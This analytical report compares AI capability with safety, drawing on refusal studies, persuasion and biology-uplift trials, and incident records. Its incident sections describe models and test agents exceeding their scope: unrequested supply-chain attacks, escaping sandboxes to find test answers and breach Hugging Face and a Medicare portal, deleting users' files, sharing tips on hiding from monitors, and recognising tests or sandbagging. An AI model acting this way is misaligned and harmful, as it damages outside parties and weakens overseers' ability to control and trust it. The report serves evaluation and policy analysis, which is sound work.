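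Ma and colleagues found that some agents look safe only because they can't finish complex tasks. They tested eight models on 375 harmful user requests, which ranged from open ones to ones that hid a bad purpose inside ordinary work. The test measures trained refusal as well as propensity, but it is useful here because some of the models are closely related.

The Instruct and Thinking versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B were the two most capable of the eight models by the study's own measure, but they differed sharply in how they handled harmful tasks. The Instruct version refused 74% of them, while the Thinking version, which reasons at length before it acts, refused 27%. On average across the tasks, the Instruct version carried out 24% of the harmful steps and the Thinking version carried out 69%.

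Ma and colleagues conclude that capability has no simple relationship with safety but magnifies an agent's existing weaknesses. A weak model that agrees to commit fraud will probably fail, while a strong one may succeed. Some of the Thinking version's trouble seems to come from having to plan and judge at the same time. When the researchers told it which tool to use at each step, its refusal rate rose to 70%.

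Other pairs in the study show no consistent relationship between capability and refusal. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused less often than the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash (39% versus 58%), while GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini refused at nearly the same rate (78% and 76%). The two GPT-5 models also stood out for often starting a harmful task and then stopping. About three-quarters of GPT-5's refusals came partway through, and it carried out only 14% of the harmful steps. The study found that checking during a task predicted low harm better than capability did.

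An older and broader comparison found signs of decline. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) covers 18 models available by July 2025 and sorts them into green, yellow and red zones for each type of risk. No model reached a red zone, and none reached yellow for hacking, though the 2026 results above have superseded that hacking result. Most models were green for scheming and self-replication, but several reasoning models were yellow.

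Shanghai AI Lab also reports that safety scores for hacking, persuasion, and collusion between agents fell gradually in newer models. The hacking tests measure whether a model can break into a system, so lower scores there may reflect greater capability rather than a greater propensity to hack. Readers need to know which of the two any "safety score" measures.

### Better advice that is no safer

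The newest comparison concerns harm from bad advice, which involves no attack and falls outside the expected-harm formula. For *HearsayBench*, Iranmanesh, Lotfi and colleagues (2026) wrote 400 messages from fictional people whose circumstances rule out the obvious solution. A stateless person, for example, may risk detention by going to the police. The messages only hint at these circumstances, so the model has to infer them.

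A language model graded 15 models' answers on a scale of 1 to 5. One grade measured whether the person could actually follow the advice, which the study calls "Capability" in a sense borrowed from the economist Amartya Sen. Another measured safety, with higher scores for advice less likely to lead to injury, arrest or punishment by family or employers. The table compares models from the same developer.

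| Models compared | Usable advice | Safety of advice |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 → Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.92 → 3.63 | 2.95 → 2.86 |
| Gemini 3 Flash → Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.02 → 3.63 | 2.80 → 2.91 |
| GPT-5.5 → GPT-6.1 Sol | 2.75 → 4.17 | 2.59 → 3.08 |

The Claude and Gemini models became much better at giving usable advice but hardly any safer. OpenAI's newer model improved on both, though its safety gain came mostly from avoiding physical harm. Its score for avoiding social harm, such as punishment by relatives, rose only from 2.45 to 2.68. No model averaged above 3.08 for safety.

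More capable models may also be more convincing when they are wrong. Models that did better overall had a wider gap between how caring their advice sounded and how safe it was to follow. The best models would therefore be the most likely to mislead a user who judges advice by its tone.

### GPT-6 Astra's unrequested attacks

Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI tested whether the model would go beyond its instructions during a simulated security exercise. AISI switched off the filters that normally block hacking and looked for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people install. Nobody had asked for such an attack, and the targets were outside the scope of the exercise. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of its runs, compared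 with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0% for GPT-5.5.

AISI then stated in the instructions that the exercise covered only a listed set of local systems. Astra still occasionally carried out a complete attack on simulated internet targets. It often asked for permission first and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. Sometimes it treated this reply as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The two older models never asked for permission.

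This result could arise even if propensity doesn't rise with capability, because a model has to be both willing and able to complete an attack. Suppose Astra and Sol had each started an attack in 40% of runs, and Astra finished 73% of its attacks while Sol finished 16%. They would then have completed attacks in about 29% and 6% of runs, close to AISI's results, with no difference in willingness.

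Ability probably doesn't fully explain the finding, since AISI also found that Astra engaged in a range of unauthorised activities more often than the older models. The finding is bad news for anyone using the model either way, because the software is damaged whether the newer model was more willing to damage it or just more competent.

OpenAI reached a more favourable conclusion about GPT-6 Astra, which its system card describes as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour.

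Both results could be right, because a model can behave better in everyday work and worse in rare situations that reward breaking the rules. OpenAI's test samples everyday work, which seldom gives a model much reason to attack anything. AISI drew on earlier incidents to build a situation that might tempt a model to do so. OpenAI's figure is more relevant to a business using Astra to write code, while AISI's matters more for severe harm. A system card that gave only OpenAI's figure would lead readers to underestimate the risk.

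Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI later shelved the planned October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* links the decision to concern that current safeguards may not be enough for future models.

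The decision is some evidence that a more capable model can behave less acceptably than its developer wants, though it doesn't show whether GPT-6.1 Astra behaved worse than GPT-6 Astra. It also points to a bias in comparisons of released models. If developers hold back the models that behave worst, those that outsiders can test will look better behaved than the full set of models developers have built. A weak correlation between capability and misbehaviour might then partly result from developers withholding the worst-behaved models.

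### Weaknesses of cross-model comparisons

Most of these studies include fewer than 20 models, so chance can strongly affect their results. AISI's R² of 0.097 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.31, positive or negative. If the comparison had included 20 models, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.31 would run from about −0.15 to 0.66, which is compatible with either no relationship or a fairly strong one. The finding rules out a tight link between capability and safeguards, but it can't show that there is no link.

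Models from the same company share training data, safety methods and staff, so five models from one developer provide less evidence than five from different developers. Newer models also tend to be more capable and to benefit from more recent safety research, which makes it hard to separate the effects of capability from those of time.

Pooling models from different developers can reverse a trend. Suppose Company A's three models score 40, 50 and 60 for capability and 70, 65 and 60 for safety. Company B takes safety more seriously, and its models score 70, 80 and 90 for capability and 90, 85 and 80 for safety. Within each company, safety falls as capability rises. Across all six models, however, capability and safety have a positive correlation of 0.63, because Company B's models score higher on both.

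Iranmanesh and colleagues conclude from HearsayBench that safety does not follow capability, which fits the Claude and Gemini pairs. But when all 15 models are pooled, the correlation between the overall quality of the advice and its safety is about 0.95. Much of this comes from the four weakest models, which score badly on everything. Without them, the correlation falls to about 0.70. The more accurate conclusion is that very weak models give worse and less safe advice, but a better score among good models does not guarantee safer advice.

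The choice of capability benchmark also matters. GPQA tests scientific knowledge and reasoning, which may have little to do with spotting a manipulative request. A test of how well models understand people's intentions might predict resistance better. Ma and colleagues' capability measure ranked two Qwen models above GPT-5, and another measure could change which models count as capable and dangerous.

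Models that recognise tests are a more serious problem because the bias this introduces may grow with capability. AISI put an AI agent in a closed test environment and tried to hide where it was. The agent still identified AISI by name and inferred the identity of a human operator. If more capable models recognise tests more often and behave better when they do, safety scores could stay level while behaviour outside tests gets worse. OpenAI lists this among the limitations of its own alignment results for Astra.

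Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. A model that realises its targets are simulated may attack them more freely, since nobody would get hurt. AISI calls the model's awareness of the simulation the main limitation of its Astra results, but considers it possible that the model would attempt the same behaviour outside a simulation.

Capability tests have a related weakness in that a model could deliberately do badly to seem less dangerous. In work up to October 2025, AISI found that models could do this when told to, but saw no evidence that they did it unprompted. Its detection methods were less accurate on a larger model doing a more complicated task than on small models.

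### When safety stays level and risk rises

Even without these biases, two models with the same safety score can pose different risks. Suppose an agent attempts something unauthorised in 5% of tasks and succeeds in 10% of those attempts. Over 1,000 tasks, it makes 50 attempts and causes five incidents. A successor that makes attempts just as often gets the same score on a propensity test, but if it succeeds in 60% of them, it causes 30 incidents.

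Incidents may rise even if the successor has a better safety score. Halving its attempts to 25 would roughly match the improvement OpenAI reported in serious flags for Astra, but the model would still cause 15 incidents, three times as many as the old one. To keep the number at five, the developer would have to cut the attempt rate from 5% to about 0.8%.

The same reasoning applies to people who misuse a model. On Irregular's challenges, GPT-6 Astra succeeded about 2.5 times as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. If the success rate of real attacks rose by the same factor and nothing else changed, OpenAI's safeguards would have to fail about 60% less often to keep expected harm the same. Real attacks are harder than test challenges, so the required reduction could be much smaller. But if a new model gives attackers more help, a developer that reports only that its safeguards are as good as before is reporting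 an increase in risk.

People also tend to give better agents longer jobs and wider permissions. In the example, if customers gave the more capable agent three times as many tasks, its incidents would rise from 30 to 90 with no change in its test scores. A safety document that reports an unchanged refusal rate should therefore show it next to the change in hazardous capability and the expected change in use.

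## Trials that measure effects on people

A model can score well on a biology test and still be little help to someone who doesn't know what to ask it. Researchers use the term "uplift" for how much better people do at a task with a model than with the tools they would otherwise have. The standard way to measure uplift is a randomised trial, in which researchers decide at random who gets the model and compare the groups' results.

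### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience tried to teach themselves five tasks that together stand in for the work of producing a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous questions. The researchers supplied equipment and materials but no technical instruction.

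The main outcome was completion of the three central tasks. Four people with a model completed all three (5.2%), compared with five without one (6.6%). The model group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%. Even that difference was just short of statistical significance by the usual standard.

This is weak evidence that the models made no difference, because so few people succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without a model and 40% with one. They calculate that, at the success rate they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

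A later analysis pooled all five tasks and estimated that a model made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The model may therefore have had no effect or even hindered people, but it is unlikely to have made success more than about 2.6 times as likely. Hong and colleagues also split four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, more people in the model group completed the step. The models probably helped people get further, but the researchers chose the pooled analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison.

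The trial's result is modest compared with the models' test scores. Participants could use OpenAI's o3 throughout, and o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, as one of the trial's authors points out in a post for METR (2026).

The volunteers also differed from real attackers. Most were undergraduates who worked four hours a day and could not study the tasks outside the laboratory. An attacker could work longer or recruit somebody with experience, but would also have to find a laboratory and obtain materials, which the researchers provided. Some of these differences would make an attacker more likely to succeed than the volunteers and others less likely, so the trial's success rates are a poor estimate of what an attacker could achieve.

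Publishing the result seems to have affected expert opinion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasts of biological risk converged on a notably narrower range once the forecasters knew the trial's results and each other's answers, though it isn't clear how much of this came from the trial. The forecasters also predicted that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, so they expected risk to rise with uplift, but much less than proportionally.

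### Larger effects on paper

Trials that test only planning have sometimes found much larger effects. The UK AI Security Institute asked people without a scientific background to write instructions for a virology procedure. Those with access to a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol, with an interval from 2.8 to 7.9.

Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so an odds ratio of 4.7 doesn't mean people were 4.7 times as likely to succeed. If 20% of the internet group had written a feasible protocol, the ratio would imply about 54% with a model, or 2.7 times the share. The odds ratio for the laboratory trial's main outcome is about 0.8. The two intervals barely overlap, if at all, but the studies also used different tasks, people and models.

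Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a similar contrast in work done entirely on computers. They gave 57 biology novices problems from eight test sets, some of which allowed many hours of work. With models, the novices were 4.16 times as accurate as with the internet alone (2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no model.

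The models often did better alone than the novices did with the models' help. An automated test can therefore overstate what a novice will get from a model today, but uplift could grow without a new release as people learn to use the models they have.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger planning trial that Amazon ran on one of its models before release. In the trial, 527 non-experts wrote plans for fictional attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Experts graded the plans without knowing which writers had used the model. Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as material only if it was statistically significant and worth at least a tenth of the grading scale, both when people wrote a plan from scratch and when they revised an old one.

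Only the radiological plans showed material uplift, and the biology plans showed the least. Experts rated 69% of the model-assisted chemical plans and 68% of the radiological ones at or above the level of an expert teacher, so these ratings were a poor guide to where the model would help. Amazon then trained the model against the uses it had found and updated its filters. When Amazon repeated the test, the model no longer exceeded the limits.

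Amazon's result for biology seems to conflict with the institute's 4.7. One possible reason is that Amazon asked for an entire attack plan and the institute for a single protocol. Another is that they counted results differently. When the institute grades protocols written by models, a score below 5 out of 10 means that something essential is missing. If it graded people's protocols the same way, a rise in the average from 4.6 to 5.4 could bring many of them up to 5 or higher, although a rise that small would not count as material in Amazon's trial.

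### Why a good plan may not work at the bench

In a planning exercise, the model can write the plan that examiners grade, and a novice can submit it without understanding it. In the laboratory, the novice has to carry out the instructions by hand and recognise when something has gone wrong.

Model users in Hong's trial averaged 23 prompts a day, but both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. A video shows how to hold an instrument or what healthy cells look like, which is hard to learn from text. Novices also struggled to spot bad advice. On one task, the models often recommended the wrong materials, and people with a model requested the right ones about as often as people without one. Over the eight weeks, model users became less convinced that the models were helping, while the internet group became more convinced that a model would have helped.

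Practice with models may narrow the gap. Two-fifths of the model group never uploaded a photograph of their work, although the models could process images. But people who used the models more were not significantly more successful at growing cells. The UK AI Security Institute, however, reports that novices in its own laboratory studies were more likely to succeed if they interacted more with the model. It has published no figures for those studies, and more motivated people may both use the model more and succeed more often.

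A laboratory trial can also miss a real improvement in planning. If a model raises the chance of a sound plan from 30% to 70%, and 8% of people with a sound plan can carry it out, overall success rises from 2.4% to 5.6%. In two groups of 77 people, that is about two successes compared with four, a difference too small to distinguish from luck. So the benchmark scores, the planning trials and the laboratory result don't necessarily contradict one another, but they show that a developer can't convert a test score into uplift at a fixed rate.

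### Persuasion and model size

Persuasion is easier to study because participants need only a web browser and the real task is a conversation. Researchers have therefore tested many models on thousands of people.

An early study used single written messages. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, showed 25,982 American adults either no message or one by a person or one of 24 models, then asked for their opinion on a political issue. A message from a model of average size moved opinion by 5.8 percentage points. The effect grew by 1.26 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of the model's parameter count:

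change in effect = 1.26 × ln(new size ÷ old size)

A tenfold increase in size adds about 2.9 points (1.26 × 2.3). Going from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters would have the same effect as going from 70 billion to 700 billion, although the second step adds ten times as many parameters. In direct comparisons, the leading models of early 2024 were not significantly more persuasive than a model with 7 billion parameters.

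Larger models seemed to do better mainly because they wrote coherently and argued for the right side. Once the researchers adjusted for these two factors, size no longer had a significant effect. Since the best models already had perfect scores for coherence and relevance, the researchers expected larger models to improve little further.

That prediction covered only single messages. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults each talk with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Conversations with GPT-4o were 41% more persuasive than a message it had written.

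Across all the models, each tenfold increase in training compute added 1.59 points (1.07 to 2.13) to persuasive effect. The increase was 1.83 points for models that the researchers had fine-tuned in the same way. For models that companies had fine-tuned in their own ways, it was 0.32 points and could easily have been zero. Greater scale does make a model more persuasive when other things are equal, but commercial models usually differ in other ways too.

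Training after the main run often mattered more than scale. Two versions of GPT-4o, released seven months apart and thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points in persuasiveness. The fitted trend predicts a gain of only about 3.2 points from a hundredfold increase in compute. The researchers also made a small open model about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o by having it draft at least 12 replies at each turn and send the one that a second model rated most persuasive. Both are further examples of gains that a compute threshold would miss.

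In the same study, the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Telling a model to rely on facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than a basic instruction to persuade did. The number of factual claims in a conversation was closely related to how persuasive it was, which suggests that models persuade partly by making many such claims.

### AI against expert persuaders

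*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) then compared models with people who are good at persuasion. It reports four experiments, run between October 2025 and May 2026, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 text conversations. The first three measured opinions on ten British political issues before and after a conversation. The table gives the shift in opinion compared with a chat about something unrelated.

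| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved, points | AI's advantage, points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters chose the issues, were paid to research them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Afterwards, 43 of them received about eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have said in their place. The coaching did not significantly improve their performance, and they remained 4.1 points behind.

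The AI lost its advantage only when the researchers made it write as briefly and as slowly as the debaters. The difference between it and the coached group was then 0.0 points (−1.7 to 1.6). The restriction cut its factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. In this trial, the AI beat experts by giving people more information in the same time, and the evidence doesn't show that its individual arguments were better. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants could rarely tell them apart.

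The fourth experiment tested behaviour. People talked either to an AI or to one of 18 professional fundraisers, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI raised donations by 21 pence and the fundraisers by about 7 pence.

These effects had faded by a follow-up survey in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable, and neither was any effect on donations. The participants had also agreed to a paid study and typically spent 14 minutes in each political conversation, which few people would do for an unsolicited political message. A campaign might offset the fading by talking to the same people repeatedly, but the experiments didn't test this.

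The main results of the first three experiments pool several models from different companies, so they compare people with AI in general. They show that the best models of 2025 and early 2026 could outdo experts at persuasion in text, but they provide little evidence of how much each new generation adds. Most of the laws and developers' rules described earlier would not require developers to report a further gain in ordinary political persuasion, and OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under its framework in April 2025.

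### Comparing a weaker model with a stronger one

A direct test of scaling would give the same tasks to three groups, one using an older model, one using a newer model and one using only the internet, and have the same graders score all three. There is no known trial of this kind from late 2026. The closest is the 2025 persuasion study, which compared models of very different sizes under one protocol.

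Existing biology trials can't measure the difference between model generations. Everyone in the model group of Hong's trial gained access to GPT-5 on day 28, so there was no comparison group. Zhang and colleagues mention that Anthropic ran internal trials for Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 and found notable uplift on acquiring biological weapons. But they also report that earlier uplift studies had as few as eight to ten participants, which is far too few to detect a difference between generations.

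Results from separate trials don't show a trend in uplift either, because each trial measured something different. Gupta and colleagues cite a RAND trial that found no significant difference in quality between biological attack plans made with and without the models of summer 2023. The UK AI Security Institute later found a large effect on protocol writing, and Amazon's 2026 trial found no material uplift in biology.

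Cost probably explains part of the gap. If 6.6% of novices succeed with the internet alone, as in Hong's trial, the standard formula gives about 320 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting that a model doubles that rate. Distinguishing that model from an older one that multiplies the rate by 1.4 would take about 1,000 people per group, each spending weeks in a laboratory. Counting completed steps instead of finished projects, or starting with easier tasks, would reduce these numbers.

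Trials also tend to lag behind the models people are using. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) measured this delay in medicine, using 5,775 publications that named a model. The median randomised trial appeared 21 months after the release of the newest model it named, compared with three months for the median preprint. Half of the randomised trials that named a model didn't specify which version they used.

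Biosecurity trials may be faster than medical ones, which have their own approval procedures. Hong's results appeared six months after the last session. Bin Tareaf and colleagues also conclude that the delay is largely avoidable, because 62% of the randomised trials had tested a model family that its developer had stopped updating. Trials of families still in development were no further behind than other kinds of study. But outside researchers can rarely start before a model's release, so a trial that takes eight weeks usually can't appear in a system card published on launch day. To report uplift at launch, a developer has to run the trial itself, as Amazon did, or give outsiders early access.

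## Incidents in deployed systems and in developers' tests

Incident records document harms that researchers could not ethically cause in a trial. They can show whether the damage came from the most capable models of the time, and whether anything the developer had published would have warned people. They can't show how much harm a more capable model adds, because they have no comparison group and the cases aren't a random sample.

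### Popular products with ordinary abilities

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Within days, users were posting examples of the model flattering them and endorsing bad ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. In a post-mortem on 2 May, it said that it had changed the training rewards, partly by adding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that its release process included no test for sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement with the user. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because the test scores looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like it.

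GPT-4o was nearly a year old when OpenAI updated it, nine days after releasing the much stronger o3. The update mattered because about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. In its August 2024 system card for GPT-4o, OpenAI discussed emotional reliance on the voice feature but reported no test for sycophancy, and it wrote no new card for the update.

The link between companion chatbots and self-harm is harder to establish. In October 2024, a mother in Florida sued Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, eight months after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She argued that the product had fostered an intense attachment and failed to steer him towards help. Character.AI and Google, which she had also sued, agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether the chatbot contributed to his death. Character.AI's models were not among the most capable overall,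 and the harm she alleged did not depend on skill at science or coding. The company had no known system card on how long, intimate conversations affect teenagers.

In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old in California sued OpenAI over his conversations with GPT-4o before his death that April. OpenAI denies responsibility, but it acknowledged that its safeguards for self-harm work best in short exchanges and can weaken in long ones. OpenAI already tested whether its models refused requests about self-harm, so the gap was more in how it tested than in which risks it tested for. In October 2025, OpenAI published an addendum to the GPT-5 system card with scores for emotional reliance and mental health emergencies, and promised to add both to its standard tests.

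OpenAI also estimated that 0.15% of its 800 million weekly users, or 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The estimate doesn't measure harm caused by ChatGPT, but with this many users, a fault that appears in only a tiny share of conversations could affect a large number of people.

Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X used xAI's chatbot, Grok, to turn photographs of real women, and some of children, into sexualised images. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children. On 9 January, xAI restricted image generation on X to paying subscribers, and within a week it announced a block on such edits of real people.

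Rival image editors had similar abilities, and apps for undressing people in photographs had existed for years. xAI differed in putting a free, weakly restricted tool inside a large social network. Its six-page model card for Grok 4 covered severe risks such as weapons and hacking but included no results for edited photographs.

xAI could have tested for this, because the image is itself the harm and a tester doesn't need to know what the user will do with it. The pass mark would have needed care, though. At the limit of 1 in 20 in xAI's framework, a million requests for abusive images could still produce almost 50,000 of them.

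A capability threshold would have missed all of these cases. An exposure rule would have caught the GPT-4o and Grok failures only if it also covered updates and added features, because neither failure came from the release of a new flagship model.

### Break-ins that involved capable models

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used its coding product, Claude Code, to try to break into about 30 organisations, and had succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for only a few decisions. The model also made mistakes, such as reporting login details that didn't work. Claude was among the best coding models of its time, and the attackers would probably have needed far more human labour with a weaker one. Anthropic's system cards already covered hacking,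 but its account of the campaign included few technical details that outsiders could check.

That attack used a released product, but the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face began in an internal OpenAI test. OpenAI was measuring how well two models could exploit software flaws without the filters it uses in its products. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents running on these models escaped their isolated environment and searched online for the test answers. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems, ran their own code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Fortune (2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee who helped investigate as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

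The agents needed high capability to find and use previously unknown flaws. An internal research model did most of the damage, although an agent running on the other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reproduced an attack first developed with the stronger model. OpenAI describes the internal model as "comparable in scale" to GPT-5.6 Sol but trained for persistence and for working with other agents. A rule based on size or training compute might therefore have treated the two models alike.

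Capability alone wasn't enough, though. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some may be impossible. These tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an unauthorised message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI let them work for longer.

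OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around the limits of a task, and that agents probed their surroundings more often as one training run went on. Earlier comparisons between companies' models showed little connection between capability and propensity, but in this case OpenAI's effort to make a model more persistent seems to have increased both.

In preliminary experiments after the breach, OpenAI gave its models the instructions and software it uses in its commercial coding product. Attempts to compromise systems outside the task fell by more than 99%. This supports OpenAI's claim that its customers faced a lower risk than the test suggests. Hugging Face was still exposed to the risk in the test, although it wasn't running the test and had never agreed to take part.

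Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that, in the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta both reported break-ins similar to OpenAI's during their own tests. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three real organisations in misconfigured tests dating back to April. OpenAI has also described incidents involving its models in tests run by the UK AI Security Institute, which had allowed internet access on purpose, and Irregular, which had left it open by mistake. Testing for dangerous abilities can therefore expose outside systems to some of the harm it is meant to prevent.

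The argument that high capability was necessary is weakest for the Australian case. In June 2026, OpenAI asked an internal agent to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian agency, the agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme. It viewed aggregate statistics and internal file names that were not public, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

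OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the breach was "not super-sophisticated", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He had an interest in playing it down, but if he is right, a less capable model might also have carried it out. The agent still had to be able to notice a weakness and exploit it without instructions. It also lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public models, which may have mattered more than its capability.

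Some harm from leading products requires hardly any technical skill. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) records that GPT-5.6 Sol deleted users' files and entire databases without their consent, which any program with the right permissions could do. People may have given the model those permissions because it was good at long tasks, so its capability may have contributed indirectly. OpenAI had warned of the potential risks, but the warning didn't prevent the losses.

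### How long disclosure took

| Case | Setting | Event | First public account | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Released product | 25 April 2025 | Users' posts | Days at most |
| Death of a Character.AI user | Released product | February 2024 | October 2024, through his mother's lawsuit | 8 months |
| Grok images | Released product | From late December 2025 | Visible on X at once | Almost none |
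| Espionage with Claude Code | Released product | Detected in mid-September 2025 | 13 November 2025 | 2 months from detection |
| Break-ins by Anthropic's models | Tests | From April 2026 | 30 July 2026 | 3 months or more for the earliest |
| Medicare portal | Internal test | 19 June 2026 | 24 September 2026 | 97 days |
| Hugging Face | Internal test | 11–13 July 2026 | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | 5 and 10 days from the start |

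The public learned quickly about failures that users could see. Most of the others became public only when a company or a bereaved family disclosed them. The Hugging Face incident is the exception among the tests because the victim noticed the attack and published an account of it before anyone knew whose agents were responsible. OpenAI made the connection four days later.

Around 26 May, an internal OpenAI team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but the staff on call decided the test could continue. OpenAI accepts that it could have responded earlier to some of these signals.

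The Medicare delay had several causes. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* bases its timeline on documents the government released to parliament. Up to 54 days passed before OpenAI recorded the breach, which it did by 12 August while reviewing billions of past agent runs. OpenAI took another 29 days to email the responsible agency, Services Australia, and used an address meant for tips from the public. The agency then took five days to confirm the flaw and take the portal offline. In all, the flaw remained open for 88 days.

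OpenAI attributed its part of the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro. Kwon later conceded that it is better to inform people with partial information. A 72-hour deadline like New York's, if it covered a breach of this kind, would have cut about 26 of the 29 days. It would not have shortened the first 54 days, because a reporting deadline usually starts when someone discovers an incident. Shortening that period requires better monitoring.

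In another case, outside researchers discovered that AI agents had made more than 15,000 edits to a German wiki, sharing tips on cheating, hacking and hiding from human monitors. Fortune (2026) reports that about half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI. OpenAI, which had not disclosed the incident, then confirmed its role. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that the company's leaders had known for weeks. It adds that the EU code's deadlines cover security breaches and serious harm, and that a wiki full of agents' messages does not clearly fit either category.

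OpenAI published its reporting framework on 16 September, together with six more cases of misalignment. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*, it aims to publish within six business days when a case is ready and within 12 when a case needs a closer look. The six cases took much longer. Based on the discovery dates in Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*, OpenAI took 38 days to publish the most recent discovery and 114 days to publish those made on 25 May. The new rules still allow more time for more complicated cases, particularly those involving other organisations, which could include the breaches where outsiders most need a warning.

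### Why incident counts do not give a rate

Stanford's 2026 AI Index counted 362 AI incidents in 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024. The figures come from the AI Incident Database, a public collection built largely from news reports. Over roughly the same period, ChatGPT's weekly users grew from about 300 million to 800 million. Dividing incidents by ChatGPT users gives a fall of roughly 40%, but this isn't a true incident rate because the database also covers deepfakes, self-driving cars and other systems.

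Reporting can change as well as usage. In this invented example, the number of reported incidents doubles:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Uses of AI agents | 100 million | 400 million |
| Incidents that happen | 500 | 400 |
| Share that anyone reports | 10% | 25% |
| Reported incidents | 50 | 100 |
| Reported incidents per million uses | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Actual incidents per million uses | 5 | 1 |

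A newspaper could truthfully report that known incidents had doubled, even though the agents had become five times as safe per use. A lower rate per use also doesn't guarantee fewer incidents. If the share of incidents reported had stayed at 10%, the 100 reports in the second year would mean 1,000 actual incidents, twice as many as the year before, even though the rate per use would have halved. People need the rate to decide whether to use an agent, but a government needs the total to plan for the damage.

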